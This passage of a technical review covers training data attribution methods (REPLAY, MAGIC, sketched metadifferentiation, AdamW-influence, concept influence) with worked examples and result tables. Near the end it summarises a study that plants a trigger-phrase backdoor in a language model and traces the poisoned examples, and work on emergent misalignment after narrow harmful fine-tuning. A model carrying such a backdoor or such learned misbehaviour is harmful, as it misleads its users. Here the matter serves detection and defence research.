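In an example run of nine updates, REPLAY stores only the states before updates 1, 4 and 7. A state consists of the parameters and any other values the optimizer keeps between updates, such as momentum. The backward pass begins at update 9, so REPLAY loads the state before update 7 and repeats updates 7 and 8 to recover the states before updates 8 and 9. It then differentiates updates 9, 8 and 7, deletes the recovered states, and does the same from update 4 and then from update 1. It holds at most five states at once and repeats six updates in all.

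For a longer run, REPLAY splits the run into k segments, splits each of those into k smaller ones, and continues until a segment has only k updates. A run of T updates then requires roughly k log_k T stored states and 1 + log_k T times the updates of ordinary training. For the MNIST run of Chen and colleagues, with 15,600 updates, the choice of k would make the following difference:

| Segments per split (k) | Stored states | Memory | Training runs |
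|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 14 MB | 15 |
| 25 | 75 | 37 MB | 4 |
| 125 | 250 | 123 MB | 3 |
| No splitting, every state stored | 15,600 | 7.7 GB | 1 |

The backward pass adds to this. It includes the Hessian term that the fast version of HyDRA leaves out, without ever forming the Hessian. It works for any optimizer whose updates are differentiable.

Differentiating an update means differentiating a gradient, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic, and nobody had yet written specialized software to speed it up, as exists for ordinary training. The repeated updates must reproduce the original ones, so the data order, any random image alterations and all other randomness must stay fixed.

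Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that recomputing states is a classical technique. They preferred it to Maclaurin and colleagues' method of running the optimizer backwards because that method doesn't work for gradient descent without momentum and needs a special number format.

### Making training respond smoothly

Exact hypergradients can still be useless for improving training. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the hypergradients were infinite, and in general they did not help. Infinite values can easily arise in a long backward pass. With learning rate η, each update multiplies the backpropagated vector by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h. If ηh is 2.1, the factor is −1.1, and after about 930 such updates the result overflows to infinity in 32-bit floating point. Maclaurin and colleagues had seen finite hypergradients fail for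 a related reason: the final loss changed erratically with the learning rate.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for training procedures that are "metasmooth", meaning that a small change in the settings changes the hypergradient only slightly. They test this with three training runs. The first uses the original settings, the second shifts them by a small amount in a random direction, and the third shifts them twice as far. For each parameter j, s_j is 1 if the parameter moved the same way in both steps and −1 if it turned back, and d_j is the distance between its values in the first and third networks. The score is

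(Σ_j d_j s_j) / (Σ_j d_j)

which lies between −1 and 1. If one parameter goes from 0 to 1 to 3 and another from 0 to 2 to 1, the score is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

This test is quick and doesn't use the hypergradients, so numerical errors in REPLAY can't affect it. But it is lenient. A parameter that moves from 0 to 1 and back to 0 has a d_j of zero, so it doesn't count, and one that moves from 0 to 1 to 100 counts as perfectly smooth.

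They tried the test on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The settings were the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard recipes were not metasmooth, but several changes helped:

- wider layers and a different batch size;
- batch normalization, which rescales the values in a layer using their mean and spread over the batch, before each nonlinear unit instead of after it;
- a smaller scale for the output of the last layer.

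In their later experiments they also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a slight change in the network can switch which value gets through.

The most accurate recipes were not always metasmooth, but the most metasmooth ones came close to the best accuracy. A recipe's metasmoothness score strongly predicted how far Engstrom and colleagues could raise the validation loss by following the hypergradients, which shows that the derivatives were useful over steps of a realistic size.

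They also tested whether findings from a smoothed recipe carry over to an ordinary one. They used hypergradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images to make the network as inaccurate as possible. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% with the smoothed recipe, and from 92.8% to 82.6% when they trained a standard network on the same altered images. Most of the damage carried over, which suggests that the two recipes learn from the data in similar ways, but a particular error could still have a different explanation under each recipe.

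The same hypergradients can improve a dataset. Engstrom and colleagues repeatedly added or removed copies of training examples according to the signs of their derivatives. They used this method to choose examples for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. After training on the chosen examples, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 42.5%, compared with 41.2% after training on all the examples.

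### MAGIC: one exact hypergradient per prediction

Ilyas and Engstrom applied REPLAY to the question that HyDRA asks. Their method, MAGIC, takes the derivative of the loss on one test example with respect to the data weights of all the training examples. To predict the effect of removing a set S of training examples, it adds up their contributions:

predicted loss on j = ℓ_j(w_T) + Σ_{i in S} C(i, j)

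One hypergradient is enough for every possible set S. For the ambiguous 5 and the misread 6, a single backward replay would give the exact C(i, j) and the contributions of the other 49,999 training images to the same error.

MAGIC predicts the results of one particular training run. Ilyas and Engstrom justify this by splitting a method's expected squared error into two parts. The first is the squared difference between the prediction and the average result over many random seeds. The second is the variance of the results between seeds, which no choice of training data can explain. If the loss on a test image varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect prediction of the average will typically miss a given run's result by about 0.1. Fixing the randomness makes the second part of the error zero.

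They tested MAGIC on three tasks, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

| Model | Training data | Predictions explained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Loss on 50 test images |
| GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned | 4,608 passages from Wikipedia | Loss on 50 other passages |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned by training a small set of added parameters | 270,679 instructions with answers | Loss on 32 MMLU questions |

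With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with TRAK and with influence functions based on EK-FAC, which reached only about 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately, while the other two methods were wrong by orders of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot. The LDS doesn't measure this difference because it is a rank correlation.

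These are by far the strongest results yet for any method that predicts the results of retraining neural networks. But they are not comparable with the 0.46 that SOURCE reached on Fashion-MNIST. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE by removing half the data, not 1%, and comparing its predictions with averages over different seeds. MAGIC's test also has none of the noise between runs that can hide a method's accuracy.

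The comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC is also somewhat uneven. These methods don't follow the recorded run update by update, so they cannot predict effects that depend on its particular starting values and batches. The gap between 0.25 and 0.96 therefore combines the benefits of using an exact derivative and of following the run. HyDRA's fast version follows the run but omits the Hessian, so testing it on the same task would have separated these two benefits.

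MAGIC needs a separate backward replay for every prediction, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For ResNet-9, each replay takes about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so analyzing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than three months. HyDRA's computation instead grows with the number of training examples it tracks. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single prediction. However, the computation for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of predictions, so MAGIC's advantage should disappear by about the hundredth prediction.

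### The limits of an exact derivative

The hypergradient gives the exact slope at the full dataset, but removing many examples moves far from that point. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's LDS fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, a later paper co-written by Ilyas, repeated the ResNet-9 experiment with 500 test images and ten random seeds. The average LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. Because the randomness was fixed, this drop must come mainly from the curvature of the test loss as a function of the data weights.

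The same paper found no such drop for a language model with 92 million parameters, where the LDS was 0.995 with 1% of the data removed and 0.996 with 5% removed. This is probably because the model was fine-tuned for only 256 updates at a very small learning rate. Such a short run changes the network little, so the trained model's response to the data weights should be nearly linear.

These results don't show that we can trace a language model's behaviour to its original training data. The 92-million-parameter model first trained on 896,000 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and then on 2,048 more. The hypergradients cover only those last 2,048, about 0.2% of the passages. Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments with GPT-2 and Gemma-2B were also limited to fine-tuning. The ResNet-9 networks started from random values but trained for only 600 updates in one paper and 2,000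 in the other, compared with 15,600 in HyDRA's small MNIST run.

The need for smoothness can exclude even more of the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary updates before the recorded run were enough to make training smooth. But MAGIC then treats the resulting parameters as given, so it can't account for anything the network learned in those updates.

Training with Adam needed another change. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The square root is extremely steep near zero, with a slope of 500,000 at an average of 10⁻¹². Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the root, and with the value they used for Gemma-2B, 10⁻⁶, the slope there is only about 500. Such changes are reasonable when training a new network, but someone explaining an existing network can't change how it was trained. Retraining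 it with a smoother recipe would produce a different network, possibly with different errors.

MAGIC's contributions are also exact only for the seed used in that training run. The ambiguous 5 may have worsened the prediction for the misread 6 in one run and made no difference in another. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the predictions over several seeds to describe the training procedure in general. This is sound in principle, but ten seeds would require ten training runs and ten backward replays for every prediction.

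### Keeping the Hessian for predictions not yet chosen

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, looked for a method that, like HyDRA, doesn't require specifying in advance which predictions to explain. His example is an artist who suspects that a model's output derives from her work. To check, we would ask what the model would have produced if it had been trained without any of her pictures, but we can't know to ask this until someone has seen the output.

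Gunn objects to adding up separate contributions in such cases. Even if the sum works for random sets, it can fail for closely related examples, such as the works of one artist. It also becomes unreliable when the set is large, and more computation doesn't help. The first point is a fair criticism of MAGIC's experiments, because they removed only random sets.

His method uses forward accumulation, but not with one vector for each training example. Each vector measures how the final parameters respond when we change all the data weights together in a random pattern. A simple version uses random signs. Suppose that four training examples have contributions of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 to some test loss, which we don't know. We can measure only sums with random signs:

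| Signs for the four examples | Measured sum |
|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.7 |
| + + − − | 0.9 |
| + − + − | 0.5 |
| + − − + | −0.1 |

To estimate the fourth contribution, we multiply each sum by the sign of the fourth example and take the average: (0.7 − 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1)/4 = −0.2. The other contributions cancel because their signs agree with the fourth sign in half the measurements. The cancellation is exact here, but it required as many measurements as there were examples. With fewer, it is only approximate.

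For the small MNIST network, 500 such vectors would take 123 megabytes, compared with 12 gigabytes for HyDRA's 50,000. The run would need 500 Hessian-vector products per update instead of 50,000. But if all 50,000 contributions were about the same size, the random error in each estimate would be about ten times the contribution. The sketch can find an example or a group with an unusually large effect, but it can't rank ordinary examples.

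Gunn also goes beyond the straight-line estimate. He replaces every number in the training run with a polynomial in a symbol z, where z = 0 is the real run and z = 1 is the run with the weights fully changed. After each multiplication, he drops all powers of z above some limit. In the example with the training numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, we can do this by hand for the removal of the 4. After three updates,

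w = 0.875 − 0.75z − 0.117z² − 0.008z³

The slope alone predicted that the test loss would rise by 0.094, but it actually rose by 0.492. Substituting the polynomial into the test loss and keeping terms up to z² gives a predicted rise of 0.390, and adding the z³ term gives 0.479. In this example, the higher terms correct most of the error in the prediction from the exact derivative alone.

For many training examples at once, these terms involve products of data weights, and random real numbers no longer give the right averages because products of their squares are never negative and so can't cancel. Gunn therefore uses random complex numbers, for which these products do cancel.

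He proves that the prediction error can be made as small as desired if the higher terms shrink fast enough, a condition he calls stability. Halving the error requires about four times as many random directions. The constants in his formulas are large, so an error factor of 0.1 with a 1% chance of failure requires about 82,000 directions, each needing a training run with polynomials. Leave-one-out retraining for all 50,000 MNIST images would take fewer runs, but it wouldn't cover arbitrary groups of images.

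Gunn's experiment was much smaller. He trained microgpt, a minimal language model program, for 1,000 updates on a list of names, after smoothing its activation units and optimizer. He then predicted what the loss on the name "max" would have been without the 18 training names containing an "x". With 500 random directions, the polynomial estimates were more accurate than the straight-line estimate, even though the higher-order terms were noisier. Those terms also shrank quickly enough to satisfy the stability condition. This result supports the criticism of simply adding the effects of related examples, but it comes from only one deletion in a tiny model. Gunn did not measure how stability changes with the size of the model or dataset, which will determine whether the method is practical.

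### Mixing predictions in one replay

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the number of backward replays instead. A replay normally starts from the test gradient of one prediction. Every later step is linear in that gradient, so one replay that starts from a weighted sum of test gradients gives the same weighted sum of the corresponding hypergradients.

The mix alone doesn't show which part belongs to which prediction. The paper estimates each hypergradient as the closest combination of the mixes measured so far. Suppose there are two training examples, and two predictions have the hypergradients (3, 1) and (5, 2). Their sum is (8, 3), and the multiples of this sum closest to each hypergradient are (2.96, 1.11) and (5.04, 1.89), which are good estimates. But if the hypergradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 3), their sum is (2, 4) and both estimates are (1, 2). For the first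 prediction, this estimate ranks the two training examples in the wrong order.

To find the closest multiple, we need the dot product of the measured mix with each unknown hypergradient. Gunn's work had shown that one extra pass of forward accumulation is enough. We change all the data weights in proportion to the measured mix and compute how the final parameters change. The dot product of this change with each test gradient gives the number we need for that prediction. Each measurement therefore takes one backward replay and one forward pass, however many predictions there are.

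The paper offers two ways of choosing the mixes. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error over all the hypergradients. The best mixes depend on the hypergradients, which we don't know, so MAGE uses the test gradients instead. It first takes the longest mix of test gradients for a given total of squared weights, then the longest mix at right angles to the first, and so on.

The total squared error depends mostly on the longest hypergradients. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the lengths differed by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the quarter of the images with the longest hypergradients accounted for 99.2% of the total squared length. The LDS weights every prediction equally and ignores the scale of its scores. The other method, SPELL, is designed for the LDS. It starts with a few of MAGE's mixes, estimates each hypergradient's length, and divides by that length so that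 every prediction counts about equally. Each new mix is then chosen to measure mainly what the earlier ones have not.

With 500 predictions and 1% of the training data removed, the two methods reached the following average LDS:

| Method | ResNet-9, 50 replays | ResNet-9, 100 replays | Language model, 50 replays | Language model, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
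| Random mixes | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| One prediction per replay | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

SPELL does best everywhere, but it scores far below the 0.91 and 0.995 that 500 separate replays achieve. Better mixes could not close most of this gap. For ResNet-9, even the best 50 directions, chosen using all 500 exact hypergradients, gave an LDS of only 0.39. The hypergradients for different predictions apparently have too little in common for 50 measurements to represent them all.

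The paper compares SPELL only with other ways of using the same replays, not with TRAK or EK-FAC. Ilyas and Engstrom's result of about 0.25 for those methods came from a different recipe and only 50 test images, so it is hard to know how much SPELL's 50 replays improve on them. When each of the 50 replays measured a single ResNet-9 prediction, those 50 predictions would have had an LDS of about 0.91 and the other 450 about 0.15, a difference the averages don't show. Measuring predictions separately is therefore the better option for anyone who can choose 50 of them in advance.

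MAGE suits some predictions better than SPELL does, despite its poor results in the table. In a larger test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 replays, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 on the quarter of predictions with the longest hypergradients, the same as exact hypergradients, while SPELL had 0.76. On the quarter with the shortest, MAGE scored 0.35 and SPELL 0.59. Ranking predictions by the length of the test gradient, which takes one backward pass through the finished network to compute, gave almost the same order as ranking them by hypergradient length. A misclassified image such as the misread 6 usually has a long test gradient, so MAGE is probably the better choice for explaining a large collection of errors.

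## 2025–2026: approximate methods for modern optimizers, and their use on data

MAGIC needs a separate backward replay for every prediction, which takes too much computation when there are thousands of predictions to explain. Another line of work needs less computation. Like HyDRA, it computes one vector per training example and reuses it for every test example, but it approximates the Hessian, which HyDRA leaves out. Researchers have since adapted the method to AdamW, now the most widely used optimizer for large networks. They have also used it and simpler related methods to choose training data and to trace unwanted behaviour in language models.

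### One reusable vector for each appearance

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues compute a vector, called a data value embedding, for each time a training example appears in a batch. The vector is the SGD-influence estimate of how the final parameters would change if the example were dropped from that one update. Its dot product with the test gradient therefore estimates the step-specific leave-one-out effect.

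SGD-influence carries a test gradient backward through the run, so it never computes this vector. Wang and colleagues instead carry a matrix backward. This takes little computation because they replace each Hessian with the average over the batch of g_k g_kᵀ, where g_k is the gradient of the loss on example k. Multiplying this average by a shift takes only dot products with gradients.

Suppose two updates use one example each, with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient at the first update is (2, 0), so dropping that example shifts the parameters by (0.2, 0). If the gradient at the second update is (1, 0), its dot product with the shift is 0.2, and the second update reduces the shift by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, to (0.18, 0). If the second gradient is (0, 1), the dot product is zero and the whole shift remains. An early passage about quantum computing therefore keeps its influence unless similar passages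 come later.

The calculation starts at the last update with a matrix M of zeros. For each example in the batch, with gradient g, it computes the vector e = (η/B)(g − Mg). It then adds every e gᵀ to M and moves to the previous update. M measures how much of any shift in the weights the rest of training will remove. For a whole network, M would be as large as the Hessian, so Wang and colleagues treat each layer separately and compress the gradients with random matrices.

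They tested the method on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a text collection called the Pile. The method produced vectors for 668 training examples per second, compared with 42 for a fast implementation of influence functions, and both methods stored about 170 gigabytes. However, it needs gradients recorded during training, so it can't explain a network trained without recording them.

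They checked accuracy only on a small MNIST network trained with plain gradient descent. The estimates had a high rank correlation with retraining, both when they dropped an example from the last epoch and when they dropped it from every epoch. Influence functions had a very weak correlation and necessarily gave the same scores in both cases.

### When in training an example matters

Wang and colleagues used the vectors to examine which parts of the Pythia run most affected the final validation loss. After dividing each batch's scores by its learning rate, they found that influence was very high for a brief period at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end.

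The rise at the end occurs because later examples have fewer updates after them to reduce their effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the peak at the start to large early gradients, which move the parameters far, and to the rapid shrinking of the gradients afterward, which leaves little to undo those moves. The second part of this explanation may partly describe the approximation rather than the network. The approximate Hessian consists of products of gradients, so it shrinks whenever they do, but the true curvature need not. For example, the loss ½(w − 3)² has a curvature of 1 even at w = 3, where its gradient is zero.

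A separate experiment gives better evidence that timing matters. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M while choosing batches whose gradients pointed in a similar direction to the gradient on validation text, which takes a lot of extra computation. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 worked nearly as well as doing it throughout, and reduced the computation more than fivefold. Doing it only in the first 2,000 updates, less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit. The selection rule didn't use the vectors, so this result doesn't depend on their accuracy.

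Timing can also affect which example ranks first. When GPT-2 was trained for three epochs on Wikipedia articles, the top-ranked example for a passage about a military video game should have been the identical passage in the training data. It was after the second and third epochs, but after the first, a passage about war history ranked higher. Wang and colleagues explain that the identical passage had appeared during the stretch of low influence. The ranking correctly reflects what the run depended on, but it may surprise anyone who uses such scores to look for memorized text.

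### Effects that compound over epochs

To estimate the effect of removing an example altogether, Wang and colleagues, like Hara and colleagues, add up its vectors from all epochs. Each vector assumes that the example is missing from one update and present in all the others. If it is missing everywhere, later batches lack its curvature as well as its gradient. At an update whose batch contained example i, the shift should follow

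d_t = d_{t−1} − η_t (H_{t−1} − H_i/B) d_{t−1} + (η_t/B) ∇ℓ_i(w_{t−1})

where H_i is the Hessian of the loss on example i. The sum of separate vectors leaves out the H_i term.

In the example with the training numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, w ends at 0.875 after three steps. If we remove the 4, the sum of separate effects gives shifts of −0.5, −0.688 and −0.75 after the three steps, so it predicts a final w of 0.125. With the extra term, the shifts are −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, which give the exact final w of 0.

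In a large dataset, the correction for a single example is smaller, but it repeats every epoch. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the batch size is 64, and the example's own loss has a curvature of 10 along a shift that training would otherwise leave unchanged. Each later appearance of the example should then enlarge the shift by 1.6%, which compounds to 34% after 19 appearances. According to Deng and colleagues, *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends SGD-influence to account for this compounding, but only for plain gradient descent.

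### Why formulas for plain gradient descent fail for AdamW

Deng and colleagues divide the error of these estimates into three parts: a formula that doesn't match how the network trained, approximations in the calculation, and numerical noise, such as rounding on graphics processors. The noise was small. The largest mismatch came from the optimizer, because all the usual formulas assume plain gradient descent.

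AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, m for the gradient and q for its square:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_{t−1}

q_t = β₂ q_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_{t−1}²

w_t = (1 − η_t λ) w_{t−1} − η_t m_t/√q_t

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants such as 0.9 and 0.95. The formulas leave out a small constant in the denominator and a correction that matters mainly in the first updates. With that correction, the first step is η times g/√(g²), so every parameter moves up or down by η. Dropping an example changes this step only if it flips the sign of a parameter's gradient, whereas the formula for plain gradient descent predicts a shift of (η/B) ∇ℓ_i.

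Later in training, the main problem is that each parameter has its own scale. Suppose typical gradients are 0.1 for one parameter and 0.001 for another, and the test loss responds equally to both. Example A has a gradient of 0.1 for the first parameter, and example B has a gradient of 0.002 for the second. The formula for plain gradient descent gives A fifty times the score of B. AdamW divides the gradients by about 0.1 and 0.001, so B has about twice the effect of A.

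### Carrying a change through both averages

A dropped example changes m and q as well as the parameters, and both averages pass the change on to later updates. The new method, AdamW-influence, therefore tracks three shifts, d for the parameters, m′ for the average gradient and q′ for the average squared gradient:

m′_t = β₁ m′_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g′

q′_t = β₂ q′_{t−1} + 2(1 − β₂) g_{t−1} g′

d_t = (1 − η_t λ) d_{t−1} − η_t [m′_t/√q_t − m_t q′_t/(2 q_t^{3/2})]

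Here g′ is the change in the batch gradient. At the update that drops the example, it is −∇ℓ_i/B. At later updates it is H_{t−1} d_{t−1}, because the shifted parameters change the other examples' gradients. The last bracket combines the two ways this change affects the parameters. A smaller average gradient makes the step smaller, but a smaller average squared gradient makes it larger. At the first update the two effects cancel exactly.

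Deng and colleagues calculate this backward, as Wang and colleagues do, but with a matrix three times as wide and about three times the computation. They compress the gradients by keeping only the entries for a random selection of parameters, because compressing with random matrices would mix parameters that AdamW scales separately. For language models, they average the scores from ten such selections.

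### How well AdamW-influence predicts

To measure the true effects, Deng and colleagues repeated training with a single example dropped from a single update. They did this for 200 examples in each MNIST setting and 50 for each language model. The Spearman correlations between estimated and measured effects were:

| Network trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
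|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row. The result reversed for MNIST networks trained with plain gradient descent. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the formula for plain gradient descent scored 0.71 on the fully connected network, while AdamW-influence scored only 0.05. The gain therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimizer used in training.

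The high correlations for MNIST come from networks that had hardly trained. Each run had only 78 updates, and AdamW moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per update, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ no parameter moved by more than about 0.001. At 10⁻³, an ordinary learning rate for such a network, even the corrected formula performed poorly. The GPT-2 results are more encouraging, because 10⁻⁴ is a realistic learning rate for further training of a small language model. But those runs had only 48 updates, and the Llama runs had only 64.

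### Why the error grows with learning rate and time

After correcting for AdamW, Deng and colleagues found that nearly all the remaining error came from estimating how the parameters shift, and very little from treating the test loss as linear. In the example with four numbers, treating the test loss as linear caused most of the error, but there we removed a quarter of the training data.

Each update adds a new error because the formula treats a curved response as straight. For one parameter, the size of this error is roughly

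η (‖d‖²/√q + (Hd)²/q)

where (Hd) is the change in that parameter's gradient. The learning rate matters twice, since it multiplies the whole expression and also makes d larger. If d is proportional to η and otherwise stays about the same length, the new error grows with η³ and the error relative to d with η². A learning rate ten times as high then makes the relative error a hundred times as large. The formula also shows that parameters with very small average gradients cause trouble, because q is in the denominator. Ilyas and Engstrom had dealt with the same problem by adding a constant inside Adam's square root.

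The errors add up over the updates that follow the dropped example. In two sets of GPT-2 runs with passages of the same length, the correlation at 10⁻⁴ was 0.67 with 48 updates and 0.33 with 96 updates on twice as much text. At 10⁻⁵ it fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. For examples dropped near the end of the MNIST runs, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly, even at 10⁻³.

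Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the straight-line approximation, but their measurements also include the error from replacing the Hessian with products of gradients. Both errors would grow with the learning rate and the number of updates, so the experiments can't separate them. This matters in practice because an exact Hessian would remove only the second. MAGIC's score of 0.96 on ResNet-9 suggests that a derivative with exact curvature can stay accurate over a longer run, at least for a training recipe modified to be smooth.

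These findings cast doubt on any score that adds up an example's effects over a whole training run. The terms from early training are the least accurate because the most updates follow them, and a high initial learning rate makes them both larger and less accurate. HyDRA's MNIST run started with a high learning rate, and HyDRA's fast version adds further error by omitting the Hessian. Errors in different terms may partly cancel, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

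The formula for new errors also gives a way to find the least reliable scores without retraining. Adding it up along the recorded run takes one extra Hessian-vector product per update. On the MNIST networks, this sum had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured length of the error. It does not show whether the error lies in a direction that affects a particular prediction.

### Choosing training data a few steps ahead

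If short-range estimates are more accurate, they are a sensible basis for choosing training data. Deng and colleagues score each candidate by how much training on it now would reduce the validation loss K updates later. In their MNIST tests, they drew 64 candidates at each update and trained on the 32 with the highest scores. With K = 0, the score includes only the immediate effect, as in TracIn. A larger K accounts for how later updates change that effect, but the estimate accumulates more error.

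The best K should therefore be larger when the learning rate is lower. This held on the fully connected MNIST network, where K = 5 worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻², K = 10 at 10⁻³ and K = 25 at 10⁻⁴. Since 25 was the largest value tested, the best value at 10⁻⁴ may be higher.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on part of Tulu3, a collection of instructions with answers, and tested it on questions in several languages. The next table gives the perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token; lower is better). "Before training" means they scored the data using a completed run, then trained again on the chosen part. "During training" means they chose data at every update, with K = 2 for AdamW-influence.

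| Method | All parameters, half of the data | All parameters, 80% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, before training | 2.15 | 2.18 |
| Plain gradient descent formula, during training | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| AdamW-influence, before training | 1.96 | 1.94 |
| AdamW-influence, during training | 1.89 | 1.93 |

Matching the optimizer clearly helped. Choosing data during training helped with half the data kept, but with 80% kept the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison doesn't include random selection or training on all the data, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much a practitioner gains from any of them. When Engstrom and colleagues tested exact hypergradients on Gemma-2B, they compared selection with training on all the data and found a small gain.

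### Choosing what to explain

Two methods can disagree because they estimate different effects, and a more accurate calculation will not resolve that disagreement. Someone debugging a network therefore needs a method that estimates the effect they care about. In an experiment on clothing images by Li and colleagues, the effects of one training step and of five gave similar rankings, but the influence-function ranking, which describes training all the way to a new minimum, was nearly unrelated to the one-step ranking.

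For a practical test, they gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels random errors and looked for the training images that did most harm to 5,000 correctly labeled images. They defined "harm" as a change in the loss, in the network's raw score for the correct class, or in that score's lead over the strongest other class. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.2 for a random one:

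| Behaviour to explain | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Raw score | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Lead over the strongest other class | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Influence functions look much better than TracIn with the loss and much worse with the raw score. Removing the top tenth of TracIn's ranking and retraining raised the network's accuracy by 3.2 points with the raw score and 1.1 with the loss. The best choice differed between methods, and finding it requires some training labels known to be wrong.

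In language models, it is sometimes easier to see which part of the response to compute scores for. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions whose answers came with explanations. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that didn't match the question. Scores for the answer token found the wrong answers well, with areas under the curve of 0.64 to 0.94, while scores for the loss on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The loss on the explanation worked better for finding mismatched explanations. The average loss over the whole response found wrong answers poorly, probably because the answer is only a small part of the text.

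They then planted a backdoor, a trigger phrase that made the model give a chosen wrong answer, but only in certain contexts. Other training examples contained the same phrase with correct answers. TracIn with the raw score of the answer token ranked the harmful examples very well, with an area of 0.87, compared with 0.48 for the loss on the whole response and about 0.1 for a random ranking. It also almost never confused the harmful examples with the harmless ones that contained the trigger. Removing the top tenth and retraining reduced the backdoor's success rate from 81% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

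This is one of the clearest successes for tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data. It used TracIn, which doesn't use a Hessian, so a rough score can be enough when a concentrated group of examples causes the behaviour. The other gradient methods tested, including TRAK, did much worse, with areas of at most 0.22.

### Explaining a trait instead of a sentence

People who debug language models often want to explain a general tendency, such as flattery, rather than one response. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the test loss with a measure of that tendency inside the network. They take a direction in one layer's values that corresponds to the tendency, and ask which training examples would change the network's output along it. The rest of the calculation is an ordinary influence function. The same replacement would work for a hypergradient,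 since it changes only the test gradient.

They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmful and half benign, and had another language model score the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the examples the new method ranked highest and retraining reduced the trait on all four datasets, and the method did better than ordinary influence functions. Training only on the highest-ranked examples made the trait stronger. For insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score near 1, and the highest-ranked subset gave a score about ten times that.

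A much simpler method often did as well. It takes the dot product of the chosen direction with the layer's values for each training example, without computing any gradients. For 1,000 examples this took 57 seconds instead of about 1,170, not counting the inverse Hessian. But it sometimes failed completely when the training data looked unlike the behaviour, for example when wrong solutions to mathematics problems made the model more "evil". A person reading the data would also miss the cause in such cases, so gradients are most useful there.

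The simple method did best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simple method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8.

### Asking the question in reverse

None of this work traces behaviour back through the whole of a language model's pretraining. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) try to do so without a record of the training run in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They take a sentence the model generated, train one copy of the model to make it more likely and another to make it less likely, and look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies.

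This relies on influence being about equal in both directions. That holds for the influence function, whose formula doesn't change when the training and test gradients are swapped, but not for a hypergradient, which depends on when the training example was used during the run. The scores also leave out the sign of the influence, so they can't separate helpful passages from harmful ones.

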